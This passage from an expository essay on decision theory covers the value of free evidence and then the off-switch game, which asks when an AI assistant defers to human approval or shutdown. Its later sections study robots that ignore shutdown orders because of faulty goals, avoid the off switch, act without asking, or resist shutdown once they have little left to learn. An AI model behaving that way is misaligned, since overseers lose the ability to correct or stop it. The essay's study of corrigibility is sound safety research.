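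This agent refuses only signals of middling quality. If a favourable signal raised the chance of a gain to just 0.7, the agent would not act on it, so the signal would be worth nothing. The agent refuses the signal if that chance is between about 0.71 and 0.85, and wants it if the chance is higher. If a favourable signal guaranteed a gain, the signal would be worth 0.16. Ahmed and Salow make a similar general point. Evidence that settles a question can only improve bets on that question, but weaker evidence may move the agent's credence away from the truth. A risk-averse agent may not think the likely improvement makes up for that danger. Buchak's argument in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) also rests on the risk that evidence will mislead.

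The same pattern appears in Ahmed and Salow's second counterexample to Good's theorem, after the clock, which is a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. A fair lottery will pick a number from 1 to 100. In the first choice, you can have $5 million if the number is from 2 to 11, or $1 million if it is from 1 to 11. The second choice has the same two options, except that both also pay $1 million if the number is above 11, so the second option now pays $1 million for certain. Most people take the chance of $5 million in the first choice and the certain $1 million in the second. This combination violates expected utility theory. Under the theory's independence axiom, adding the same prize to both options in the same circumstances should not change which one is better.

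An agent that squares probabilities can have these preferences. If $5 million is worth 2 to it and $1 million is worth 1, the gamble scores 0.02 against 0.0121 in the first choice, and 0.9901 against 1 in the second. Suppose the agent can learn for free whether the number is above 11 before it makes the second choice. If the number is above 11, both options pay $1 million. If it isn't, the gamble has a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million and scores about 1.65 against 1, so the agent will gamble. Getting the evidence therefore amounts to choosing the gamble, which scores about 0.01 less than taking the sure $1 million without the evidence.

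Ye credits the economist Peter Wakker with explaining why rival theories that drop the independence axiom so often lead agents to refuse evidence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B when each is combined with a third prospect, but prefers B to A without it. If evidence ruled out the third prospect, the agent would choose B, so it prefers to choose before the evidence arrives.

Wakker and others count these refusals against the rival theories, and a risk-averse agent can pay to stay ignorant. Defenders reply that an agent which pays to avoid the evidence is not wasting money, because in the second choice it could not have had both the evidence and the certain $1 million. It knew that it would gamble if the number turned out to be 11 or below. Defenders can also point to odd results of expected utility theory. If someone's utility for money has diminishing returns and they would always refuse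 an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, the theory requires them to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

The dispute remains open. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, answers the philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who argue that only agents that maximise expected utility are rational. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs. Neth also weakens the objection that risk-avoidant agents refuse free evidence, by pointing out that agents that maximise expected utility refuse it too if they doubt their own updating. A refusal alone therefore doesn't show that an agent follows the wrong theory.

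We need only an agent's weighting function and a forecast of its later choice to predict what it will do. The forecast matters because the risk-averse agent would have no reason to refuse the signal if it could commit to ignoring it.

### Credences without exact values

An agent may have too little information to justify any exact credence. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler gives the example of a ticket that pays €100 if Germany wins the next football World Cup. Wheeler would pay at most €10 for the ticket and sell it for no less than €90, so no single price seems equally fair for buying and selling. We can represent this attitude by a set of probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

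Evidence can make such an agent's opinion less exact. *Can free evidence be bad?* illustrates this with two urns, X and Y, that each hold ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone flips a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. The agent can bet that the marble is black, winning 3 if it is and losing 1 if it is white.

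However the marbles are divided, the overall chance of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Now suppose the agent can first learn, for free, which urn the coin picked. If it is X, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because X might hold no black marbles or all of them. The same is true of Y. Either way, the value of the bet spreads from exactly 1 to a range from −1 to 3. Philosophers call this dilation.

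The agent's next choice depends on its rule for choosing when it has a range of values. Under one cautious rule, it picks the act with the best worst-case expected utility. After learning which urn it is, the agent would decline the bet, because the worst case is −1 for betting and 0 for declining. It can foresee that it will decline whichever urn it is, so learning is worth 0 and not learning is worth 1. The free evidence is therefore worth −1, and the agent would give up almost 1 unit of utility to avoid it.

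Bradley and Steele think no acceptable decision rule forces an agent to refuse free evidence. They defend a more permissive rule, which forbids an act only if some alternative is better under every probability in the agent's set. After learning which urn the coin flip determined, an agent following this rule may bet or decline, because betting is better under some of its probabilities and worse under others. The agent therefore cannot predict which it will do.

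To show how such an agent should value learning, they treat its set of probabilities as a committee. One member, Mrs Black, is sure that all the black marbles are in X. If she alone were in charge, she would want to learn which urn it is and then bet only if it is X, a plan worth 1.5 to her. But the committee might bet or decline whichever urn it is, so in her view learning could be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5. Not learning is certainly worth 1. Neither option is clearly better in her view, so the committee may choose either.

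Bradley and Steele prove that learning is always permissible under this rule. By Good's theorem, each member would do at least as well by learning first and then choosing what that member thinks best. The committee always permits those later choices, so no member can be sure of doing worse by learning. But the rule also permits the agent to pay a small sum to avoid the evidence. Bradley and Steele accept this and argue that no plausible rule for inexact credences can do better.

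Their answer removes the requirement to refuse, but the evidence no longer has a single value to the agent. In Mrs Black's view, learning which urn it is could be worth anywhere from 1.5 less to 0.5 more than not learning, depending on what the agent does afterwards. We could know this agent's goal, its whole set of probabilities and the rule it follows, and still be unable to predict whether it would accept free evidence.

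## Check whether the agent can fix its later choice in advance

An evidential agent facing Newcomb's problem would pay up to $979,000 not to see inside the opaque box, because it expects to take both boxes once it has looked. Suppose it can first set a machine to give it only the opaque box, whatever it sees, and the predictor is just as accurate about agents that use the machine. The agent then expects $990,000 whether or not it looks, so the value of a free look rises from −$979,000 to zero. If the agent couldn't avoid seeing the contents, it would pay up to $979,000 for the machine.

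Several other refusals of free evidence disappear in the same way:

| Free evidence | Agent | Value if it chooses afresh afterwards | Value if it fixes its choice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A look inside Newcomb's opaque box | Evidential | −979,000 | 0 |
| A look inside Finkelstein's white box | Causal | −0.5 | 0 |
| A signal of middling quality | Risk-averse | −0.1 | 0 |
| Which urn the coin picked | Cautious, without exact credences | −1 | 0 |
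| The first toss of a coin with an unknown bias | 20 per cent likely to become overconfident | −0.13 | 0.33 |

In the first four cases, the best the agent can do is bind itself to act as it would have acted without the evidence. In the last, it can bind itself to take the even bet on whichever side comes up first, which lets it use the toss without risking the reckless bet. The evidence can harm these agents only through how they respond to it. But John in Torture pays to spoil a signal even though no later choice depends on it.

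### Sophisticated and resolute choice

The values for choosing afresh assume sophisticated choice, in which the agent forecasts its later choice and decides what to do now based on that forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with Ulysses, who would like to hear the sirens and then sail home. A naive Ulysses sets out unrestrained, because that is the first step of the best plan, and then stays on the sirens' island for good. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees this and has his crew tie him to the mast.

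A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best given its current credences and goals, and sticks to it even if it would choose differently when deciding afresh later. Ulysses is a poor test of resoluteness because the sirens' song changes what he wants, whereas the agents in the table have the same goals throughout.

Tying Ulysses to the mast doesn't make him resolute, because the rope removes his later choice. A sophisticated agent can value a rope, or a machine that hands over one box, the same way it values any other option. A resolute agent still has the later choice and has to keep to its plan when it could do something else.

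Ye proves that if the possible results form a partition, and the agent conditionalizes and maximises expected utility, then the act that looks best after each result is the one the best plan specified for it. The agent can therefore trust its later choice, so Good's theorem doesn't require it to bind itself in advance or resolve to follow its plan. The refusals in the table arise because the agent's later choice differs from the plan.

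### Why control is enough for a causal agent

Maher showed that a causal agent never has reason to refuse a free observation if it can control its later choices. A causal agent values every plan using its present credences in the Ks, the factors it cannot influence. The plan "look, then do B whatever I see" has the same causal value as doing B without looking, because the observation is free and does not change the Ks. The best plan that includes looking is therefore at least as good as the best act without looking.

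Being able to bind its later choice can even give the agent a reason to look. Suppose Finkelstein is 90 per cent reliable and the coin in the white box is as informative as in Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's version with 60 per cent reliability. An agent that looks will bet regardless of what it sees, so looking is worth −0.5. If it can bind itself to bet only when it sees heads, looking is worth 0.083, as it was in that version.

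The plan a causal agent wants to commit to depends on when it can commit. *Functional Decision Theory* points out that a causal agent in Newcomb's problem would bind itself to take one box if it could do so before the prediction, because that would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. After the prediction, binding itself would only cost the agent $1,000. An evidential agent would bind itself at either time.

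### Conditionality

Ahmed and Salow propose a replacement for Good's theorem, which they call Conditionality: a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so for free. Suppose that an agent can bet on heads or on tails. If it can make the bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow, it has four options:

- heads if it rains, and heads if it doesn't
- heads if it rains, and tails if it doesn't
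- tails if it rains, and heads if it doesn't
- tails if it rains, and tails if it doesn't

The first and last options ignore the weather, so the new menu still includes both of the original bets.

The proof generalises this observation. Let M be the original menu and Q a question whose possible answers form a partition. The new menu contains every rule that assigns an act in M to each answer. For any act A in M, one of these rules assigns A to every answer, so it yields the same prize as A in every state of the world. The new menu therefore contains an equivalent of every act in M, and its best option is at least as good as the best option in M.

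This argument doesn't require the agent to maximise expected utility or to conditionalize. The agent only needs to rank its options consistently, with ties allowed. The answers must form a partition because a rule might otherwise give impossible instructions. Ahmed and Salow's example is a rule to buy a car if it is Japanese but not if it has four-wheel drive, which can't be followed for a Toyota Land Cruiser because it is both.

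An agent can make its bet depend on a fact without ever learning that fact. Ahmed and Salow imagine an agent that bets through a computer, which can choose the bet based on what the coin is made of. Similarly, a program that could read the unmarked clock would buy the winning bet and earn 40 cents every time, while an agent that glances at the clock always loses 60 cents.

A binding answer from Alice also makes Rob's act depend on a question, whether or not he hears her answer. But it limits Rob to one rule, "book if she approves and otherwise don't", so he can't choose "book whatever she says". Conditionality therefore does not guarantee that a binding answer is worth having. If lightning gave the answer, following that rule would be worth 6 to Rob, while booking outright would be worth 10.

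Good's theorem follows from Conditionality if we add two premises. The first is that every observation completely answers some question, but a glance at the clock doesn't. The second is that choosing after learning the answer leads to the same result as picking the best rule beforehand. An agent with the common preferences in Allais's lottery violates the second premise. It will gamble if it learns that the number is 11 or below, even though, before learning this, it preferred the rule of taking the sure million.

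### When using the new menu is itself evidence

The proof treats taking one box and following the rule "take one box whatever the answer" as the same act, because they yield the same prizes in every possible world. But for an evidential agent, one may be worse news than the other. Suppose Newcomb's predictor puts the million in the box only if it expects the agent to take one box by hand rather than with a program. Taking one box by hand is worth $990,000. Having a program take one box is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and having it take both is worth $11,000. An evidential agent would pay up to $979,000 to avoid having to use the program, even though the program is free and could make the same choice.

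If acting by hand and acting through a program count as different acts, then the new menu no longer includes the old one, and the proof does not apply.

A causal agent has no such problem with the program, because it uses the same credences to value an act whether it does the act itself or has the program do it. But it may still leave the program closed if it has to open it before picking a rule. Suppose Finkelstein had predicted, with 90 per cent reliability, whether the agent would open the program. Opening it would then raise the agent's credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.9, and the agent would instruct the program to bet. By the credences the agent has before opening the program, that bet is worth −0.5, so it would leave the program closed. Conditionality is safe for a causal agent that accepts the program and picks the rule in a single choice. For an evidential agent, it is safe if every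 act is equally good news whether the agent does it directly or through the program.

### Comparing two sources of evidence

Good's theorem is about choosing between some evidence and none. Ye defends a broader principle, the Comparative Value of Evidence for the Resolute, about choosing between two free sources of evidence. It applies to an agent that is certain it will follow the best plan, by its present standards, that its chosen source makes possible. Such an agent should never prefer the less informative source.

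Source A is more informative than source B if we can reproduce B's results by adding random noise to A's, but not the reverse. The noise must not depend on the state. Ye compares a weather forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time with one that is right 80 per cent. If we reverse the better forecast with probability 1/8, it is right with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8, like the worse one.

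An agent with the better forecast can therefore carry an umbrella on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry days, as if it had the worse forecast. It can also manage 90 per cent and 10 per cent, which it could not do with the worse forecast. Ye proves that an agent with a more informative source can always follow any plan it could have followed with a less informative one, a result that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell in 1951. The rest of the argument is the same as for Conditionality, since having more plans to choose from cannot hurt an agent that will pick the best one and follow it.

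The principle covers expected utility theory, Buchak's risk-weighted theory and most other rivals. It also covers many rules for agents without exact credences. It covers any such rule under which a permissible option stays permissible when other options are removed from the menu. One exception to the principle is regret theory, in which an option's value depends on what else the agent could have had.

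The agent does not even need to update its credences sensibly. In Ye's example of a clock with four positions, the agent correctly registers its evidence 80 per cent of the time. It loses 40 cents on average if it conditionalizes and then buys the bet that looks better, but gains 20 cents on average if it resolves beforehand to buy the opposite bet.

Ye objects that Conditionality is too weak for this purpose, because an agent that decides immediately already makes its act depend on a trivial question, such as whether a double-headed coin will land heads. This objection seems unfair, since Conditionality applies to every question the agent can freely use, including informative ones. But unlike Ye's principle, Conditionality doesn't cover how to compare two unreliable forecasts.

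Ye excludes cases in which acts and states depend on each other, so the principle does not cover Newcomb's problem or Finkelstein's experiment. Maher's result covers those cases for causal agents. An evidential agent has no similar guarantee, as the case of the predictor that penalises programs shows.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory is meant to give an agent the benefits of a binding plan without anything that binds it. The agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, including results that occur because someone else predicted that output. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines the theory as choosing a whole rule for responding to possible observations, and evaluating that rule without taking into account what the agent has actually observed.

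They apply this definition to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to take one box after seeing the million. Causal and evidential agents both take two boxes because they can see what is there. With a predictor that is 99 per cent accurate, they can expect $11,000. A functional agent follows the rule "take one box if the million is there, and both if it isn't". That rule is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, which is $10 more than taking one box without looking.

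MacDermott and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the agent ignoring what it has observed, not to the theory's unusual view of causation. They note that a causal agent that chose its rule the same way would also take one box.

*Functional Decision Theory* claims that agents that follow the theory never value information negatively and never need to commit to a choice in advance. The first claim is plausible in most cases because a decision rule can always ignore an observation, but it has the same weakness as Conditionality. If a predictor filled the box only for agents it expected not to look, a functional agent would have good reason not to look. Defenders could answer that such a case penalizes the act of looking.

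### Will the agent keep to its plan?

A functional agent that sees the million in one box still leaves the $1,000 behind, even though taking it would not reduce the million. An evidential agent that has only resolved to take one box faces the same temptation to take the extra money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against one's preferences to honour an earlier plan seems "to defy the very notion of preference". Any value the agent places on keeping its commitments should already count in how it values the outcomes, and an agent that cannot depart from its plan has no later choice to make.

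Bermúdez (2010) argues that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but would have to guide action from another. The agent has good reason to want to be resolute before it looks, but it has to act after looking, when its reasons for the plan may no longer motivate it.

Philosophers who defend resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, reply that a rational agent should treat its future decisions as parts of a single choice. Buchak suggests the dispute may depend on whether an agent is one person extended over time or a series of momentary selves with separate interests. Ye takes no side, so the comparative principle applies only to agents that are certain of their resolve.

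That certainty is a demanding condition. Suppose an evidential agent has credence k that it will still take only one box after looking in Newcomb's opaque box, and that the predictor is 99 per cent accurate about the agent's final choice. Looking is then worth $990,000k + $11,000(1 − k), which is $979,000(1 − k) less than taking one box without looking. Even if the agent is 99 per cent sure it will take one box, looking for free lowers its expected payoff by $9,790. A device that carries out the plan automatically would remove this doubt, but it would also prevent the agent from abandoning a plan that turned out to rest on a mistake.

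## Calculate the value of deferring in the off-switch game

Because Alice's answer is binding, we cannot use Good's theorem alone to decide whether Rob should defer to her. We also need to calculate the value of deferring, which is the utility Rob expects from proposing the hotel and accepting her answer, minus the utility it expects from the best act it could choose without asking. For now, we assume that Rob maximises expected utility, is certain to conditionalize, and gets no evidence about Alice's tastes from its own acts. Causal and evidential agents then calculate the same values.

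### The game

An assistance game has a human and a machine as its players, and both receive the same payoff, which measures how good the outcome is for the human. The human knows what she wants, and the machine can learn about it from what she does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the first version in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". (Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's goals from their behaviour.)

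The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single decision. A robot is considering an act that has utility U for the human, who knows U. The robot can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human approves an act with utility U, and let E stand for an average weighted by the robot's credences. The value of deferring is

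Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

In many decision problems, an agent that is unsure of its goal can act on the average of the goals it thinks possible, just as it would if it were certain of that average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this assumes the agent cannot learn more about its goal. The assumption fails in the off-switch game because the human's answer depends on U, so the agent can learn about U from it.

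### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the human approves the act exactly when U is at least zero. Let G, the expected gain, be the probability that the act helps her times the average benefit when it does. Let L, the expected loss, be the probability that the act harms her times the average harm when it does, written as a positive number.

Acting at once is worth G − L, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth G, because the human lets every helpful act through and stops every harmful one. The value of deferring is therefore G − max(G − L, 0), which equals whichever of G and L is smaller. Neither G nor L can be negative, so the robot never loses by deferring. If the robot thinks the act might help or might harm, both G and L are positive and deferring is strictly best.

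In the version of Russell's hotel example we have used so far, with utilities from −40 to 60, G is 0.6 × 30 = 18 and L is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Deferring has an expected utility of 18, compared with 10 for booking at once, so the value of deferring is 8.

Neth also considers a Rob that is 90 per cent confident that Alice would like the hotel, with the utility equally likely to lie anywhere from −10 to 90. G is now 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 and L is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Booking is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5, so the value of deferring falls to 0.5. Rob still prefers to ask, unless taking up Alice's time would lower her utility by more than 0.5.

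The value of deferring falls quickly as Rob's doubts shrink. If the range is always 100 wide and the worst possible outcome is −w, then L is w²/200. When w is 1, Rob gains only 0.005 by deferring. The pattern is similar if Rob's credences follow a normal distribution. With a mean of 10, the value of deferring is about 4.0 if the standard deviation is 20, 0.8 if it is 10, and 0.04 if it is 5.

A designer could make the robot more inclined to defer by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this also makes it less useful. They model a robot that gets a noisy indication of a customer's preferences before it plays the game. The average payoff is highest when the robot's uncertainty is exactly what the evidence supports. Extra uncertainty lowers the payoff, and the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

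### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to stop it, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

We can measure how much human error a robot should tolerate. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she would like the hotel. Rob then gets only a share 1 − e of the gain, and suffers a share e of the loss. Deferring is worth

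(1 − e) × G − e × L = G − e × (G + L)

The expected value of deferring is 18 − 26e for the unsure Rob, where e is Alice's error rate. This is less than the 10 it gets by booking when e is above 8/26, or about 31 per cent. For the confident Rob, the value of deferring is 40.5 − 41e, which is less than 40 when e is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent. In general, a robot that would otherwise act should defer only if the error rate is below L/(G + L). A Rob with a worst case of −1 would stop deferring if Alice answered wrongly more than about once in 10,000 times.

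The two kinds of mistake do not matter equally. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the human's error rate depend on whether the act would help or harm her. Their robot needs five numbers: the probability that the act helps, the average gain if it helps, the average loss if it harms, and the probability of a correct answer in each case. Let r be the rate at which Alice refuses hotels she would like, and a the rate at which she approves hotels she would dislike. Rob does better by deferring than by booking if

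r × G < (1 − a) × L

If Alice never refuses a hotel she would like, the confident Rob should defer to her even if she approves nearly every hotel she would dislike, because it would otherwise book all the bad ones. But if she refuses one good hotel in 50, Rob should book without asking, even if she never approves a bad one. So a robot that is confident in its plan has reason to avoid the off switch mainly because people might press it by mistake.

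A fixed error rate also ignores the fact that people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The original paper allows for this by making the probability of approval

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

A human with β close to zero almost always answers correctly, and one with a very large β answers almost at random. If β is 10, she approves an act that would cost her 5 about 38 per cent of the time, but one that would cost her 30 only about 5 per cent of the time. If the robot's credences follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

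Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot)

The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random, as the lightning does. The first term is what it gains because her answers depend on U. This term multiplies the robot's uncertainty σ² by the slope π′(U), which measures how quickly her probability of approving rises as the act gets better for her.

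*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) reduces this to one test. The robot should defer if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). If the mean μ is 10 and the standard deviation σ is 20, the robot should defer if β is at most 20. If σ is 5 instead, β can be at most 1.25.

Rob should tolerate more mistakes from Alice in this model than in the one with a fixed error rate. If we give the confident Rob the same credences as before but use the formula for π(U), he should defer as long as β is below about 6.6. At that threshold, Alice gives the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time, whereas the limit is 1.2 per cent when her errors are unrelated to the stakes. Most of her mistakes are about hotels that make little difference to her, so they only slightly reduce the value of deferring. To predict whether a robot will defer, we need to know which mistakes it expects people to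 make as well as how many.

### Hearing the answer and obeying it

Suppose Alice's error rate is fixed at 2 per cent and the confident Rob hears her refuse. The probability that she would like the hotel but refuses is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, and the probability that she would dislike it and refuses is 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. Rob's credence that she would dislike the hotel is therefore 0.098/0.116, or about 84 per cent. But she would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8, and Rob will book anyway if her answer is only advisory.

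Rob would also book if she approved, so her advice cannot change what Rob does and is worth nothing. If her answer is binding, Rob has to give up the booking whenever she refuses. This lowers the value of deferring by 0.018 × 45 − 0.098 × 5 = 0.32, from 40 to 39.68.

Neth uses this case to distinguish valuing information from deferring. Rob satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem, so it would never give anything up to avoid hearing Alice, but it refuses to be bound by what she says.

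| Alice's error rate | Unsure Rob: hearing | Unsure Rob: deferring | Confident Rob: hearing | Confident Rob: deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 7.74 | 7.74 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2% | 7.48 | 7.48 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 | −3.6 |
| 40% | 0 | −2.4 | 0 | −15.9 |

Hearing Alice's advice and deferring to it differ in value only when Rob would ignore the advice. In that case, obeying her loses value, and the loss grows with her error rate.

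Neth accepts that Rob is reasonable not to defer in such cases if its prior credences are reasonable, since it expects Alice to do better this way. But the off-switch game was supposed to help designers who can't write down a correct goal, and it is presumably just as hard to write down correct credences about what people want. Rob would defer whatever its credences were if people never made mistakes, but when they might, a Rob with badly chosen credences can be confident in a terrible plan and treat every objection as an error. Neth applies this to Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

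Neth also doubts that designers could avoid the problem by making Rob certain that people answer correctly. People lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves, and an assistant that could not account for this would do badly at many tasks.

### When the robot has the wrong model

So far, Rob's credences about Alice have been uncertain but not mistaken. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when a robot's credences about a human are mistaken. The robot receives a series of orders and decides whether to follow each one, so the orders are advisory. It learns what the human wants from the orders she has given, and the paper compares its results with those of a robot that obeys every order.

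They prove that, if the robot's model is correct, it does at least as well as the obedient robot, and that it obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. The robot becomes less obedient as it learns, and in the long run it follows an order only when that order is the best one the human could have given. The less reliable the human is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn from her.

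The results are worse if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose Alice turns down hotels without a lift, but Rob's model includes only price and location. Rob cannot represent her real reason, so it will tend to treat her refusals as mistakes. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

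They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys about its first ten orders. For each one, it checks whether its own way of learning would have led it to obey if that had been the only order it received. A robot with a good model should nearly always pass, and a robot that fails should obey from then on.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this test relies on the rest of the robot's software working. Suppose a bug makes the robot treat a good action and a bad one as the same, and always carry out the bad one. The robot will seem to predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then do the wrong thing indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, it will ignore every request to do so.

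In Carey's main example, the robot's goal may contain a programming error. The human can order a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan. The risky plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a misplaced sign makes the robot count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A robot with this fault prefers the risky plan whatever it learns about the human's preferences, so it ignores her orders.

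The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5 per cent of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected payoff. The other 95 per cent of cases contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the human would do better not to use the robot. An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because a faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

A switch that works regardless of what the robot thinks does help. The human can order the safe plan and switch the robot off if it starts the risky one, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the benefit disappears if the robot can find a way to reach its goal while avoiding the switch. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, the robot will shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly matches the value the robot would otherwise expect to achieve, any small advantage in avoiding the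 switch, such as reusing its hardware, will make the robot avoid it.

The theorem assumes that the robot has the right credences about what the human wants, but in Carey's example it doesn't. Carey concludes that designers still need a working shutdown mechanism that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove. Ideally, this would be a small piece of code that they can verify separately and that can override everything else. I think the possibility of wrong credences is the more serious objection to relying on the robot's uncertainty, because people are most likely to need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake.

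### When the robot knows something the human does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists conditions under which an agent in an assistance game will shut down when asked, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. The more common worry is that a capable machine will know things the human doesn't, rather than the reverse.

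Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that this can give an assistant a reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her assistant has written code to do the job. The code is equally likely to be the legacy type, which works on version 1.0, or the modern type, which works on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The payoffs from running the code are:

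| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from its request. With version 1.0, approving would be worth an average of −1, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it would be worth an average of 2, so she approves. The expected payoff is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

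The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The user then knows that any code it asks about is modern, so she approves only if she has version 2.0. The four combinations are worth 3, −1, 0 and 5, so the expected payoff is 7/4. Because the assistant doesn't ask when a mistake would do little harm, its question gives the user useful information when a mistake would do a lot of harm.

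If the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had written, she would approve only the two combinations that work, and always asking would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. In general, Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell her all of it.

Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the human more but still incomplete information, or giving the assistant a limited way to send her messages, makes the assistant defer less often. These changes can never lower the best achievable payoff, but they can make a new plan possible, and sometimes that plan requires the assistant to act without asking.

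In these examples, the assistant's failure to defer is good for the user, because both players are maximising her payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that such failures are still worth studying, because it is useful to know when a system would avoid being shut down, whether or not that is good, and because the model's payoff may not capture everything people care about.

### When there are several robots

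Agrawal and colleagues show that two agents that would each defer when alone may both refuse to when they act together. In their example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign if its agent asks first. If both run, they share a budget, and the total payoff is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would earn alone. Each agent's credences have a mean of 0.48 for its own campaign and −0.48 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The manager's answers follow the formula for π(U), with β = 1.

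If the other campaign is certain not to run, each agent defers, because the 0.48 it expects from launching is just below the threshold of σ²/(2β) = 0.5. The first agent expects 0.49 from asking. If it instead expects the second agent to launch without asking, it expects −0.10 from launching its own campaign as well and −0.18 from asking. Asking is worse because the manager might stop the first agent's campaign and leave only the other one running, which the first agent thinks is bad for the company.

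The second agent reasons the same way. The only pure Nash equilibrium (a pair of non-random choices where neither agent would gain by switching alone) is for both to launch without asking.

The result depends on how the agents' contributions combine. If the payoff from two campaigns is the sum of what each would earn alone, agents that defer when alone also defer together, because what one agent adds does not depend on what the other does. Otherwise, each agent has to compare the threshold with what its act would add, given what the other agent is doing. An agent that expects its act to add 0.4 when alone would defer, but it would not defer if the other agent's act raised this to 0.55.

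### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Deferring is valuable to the robot because it is unsure what Alice wants. If it knew exactly, deferring would gain it nothing, and would leave it worse off on average if Alice might answer wrongly. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this to object to relying on uncertainty to keep machines under human control. Once an agent has learned all it can from people, it has no reason to defer to them. If it can foresee this, it may resist being shut down now, so that it can finish learning and then act on what it has learned.

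Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the human's answer is the only source of information about U. If there were others, the robot might disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. If the unsure Rob could find out exactly how much Alice would like the hotel by reading her old reviews, reading them and then deciding would be worth 18. If Alice answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 18 − 26 × 0.05 = 16.7, so Rob would rather read the reviews and decide for itself.

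An agent has a reason to defer to people only if what they do depends on what they want, and in that case it can learn what they want by watching them. The article considers making the agent believe that it cannot learn this way, but an agent that believed this would have no reason to accept people's decision to switch it off. If the agent has some uncertainty that no evidence could resolve, it will act on the average of the goals it still thinks possible, as if it had a single fixed goal.

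Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, but not about whether people want paperclips. It would welcome our opinions about the colour but have no reason to accept our objections to the paperclips.

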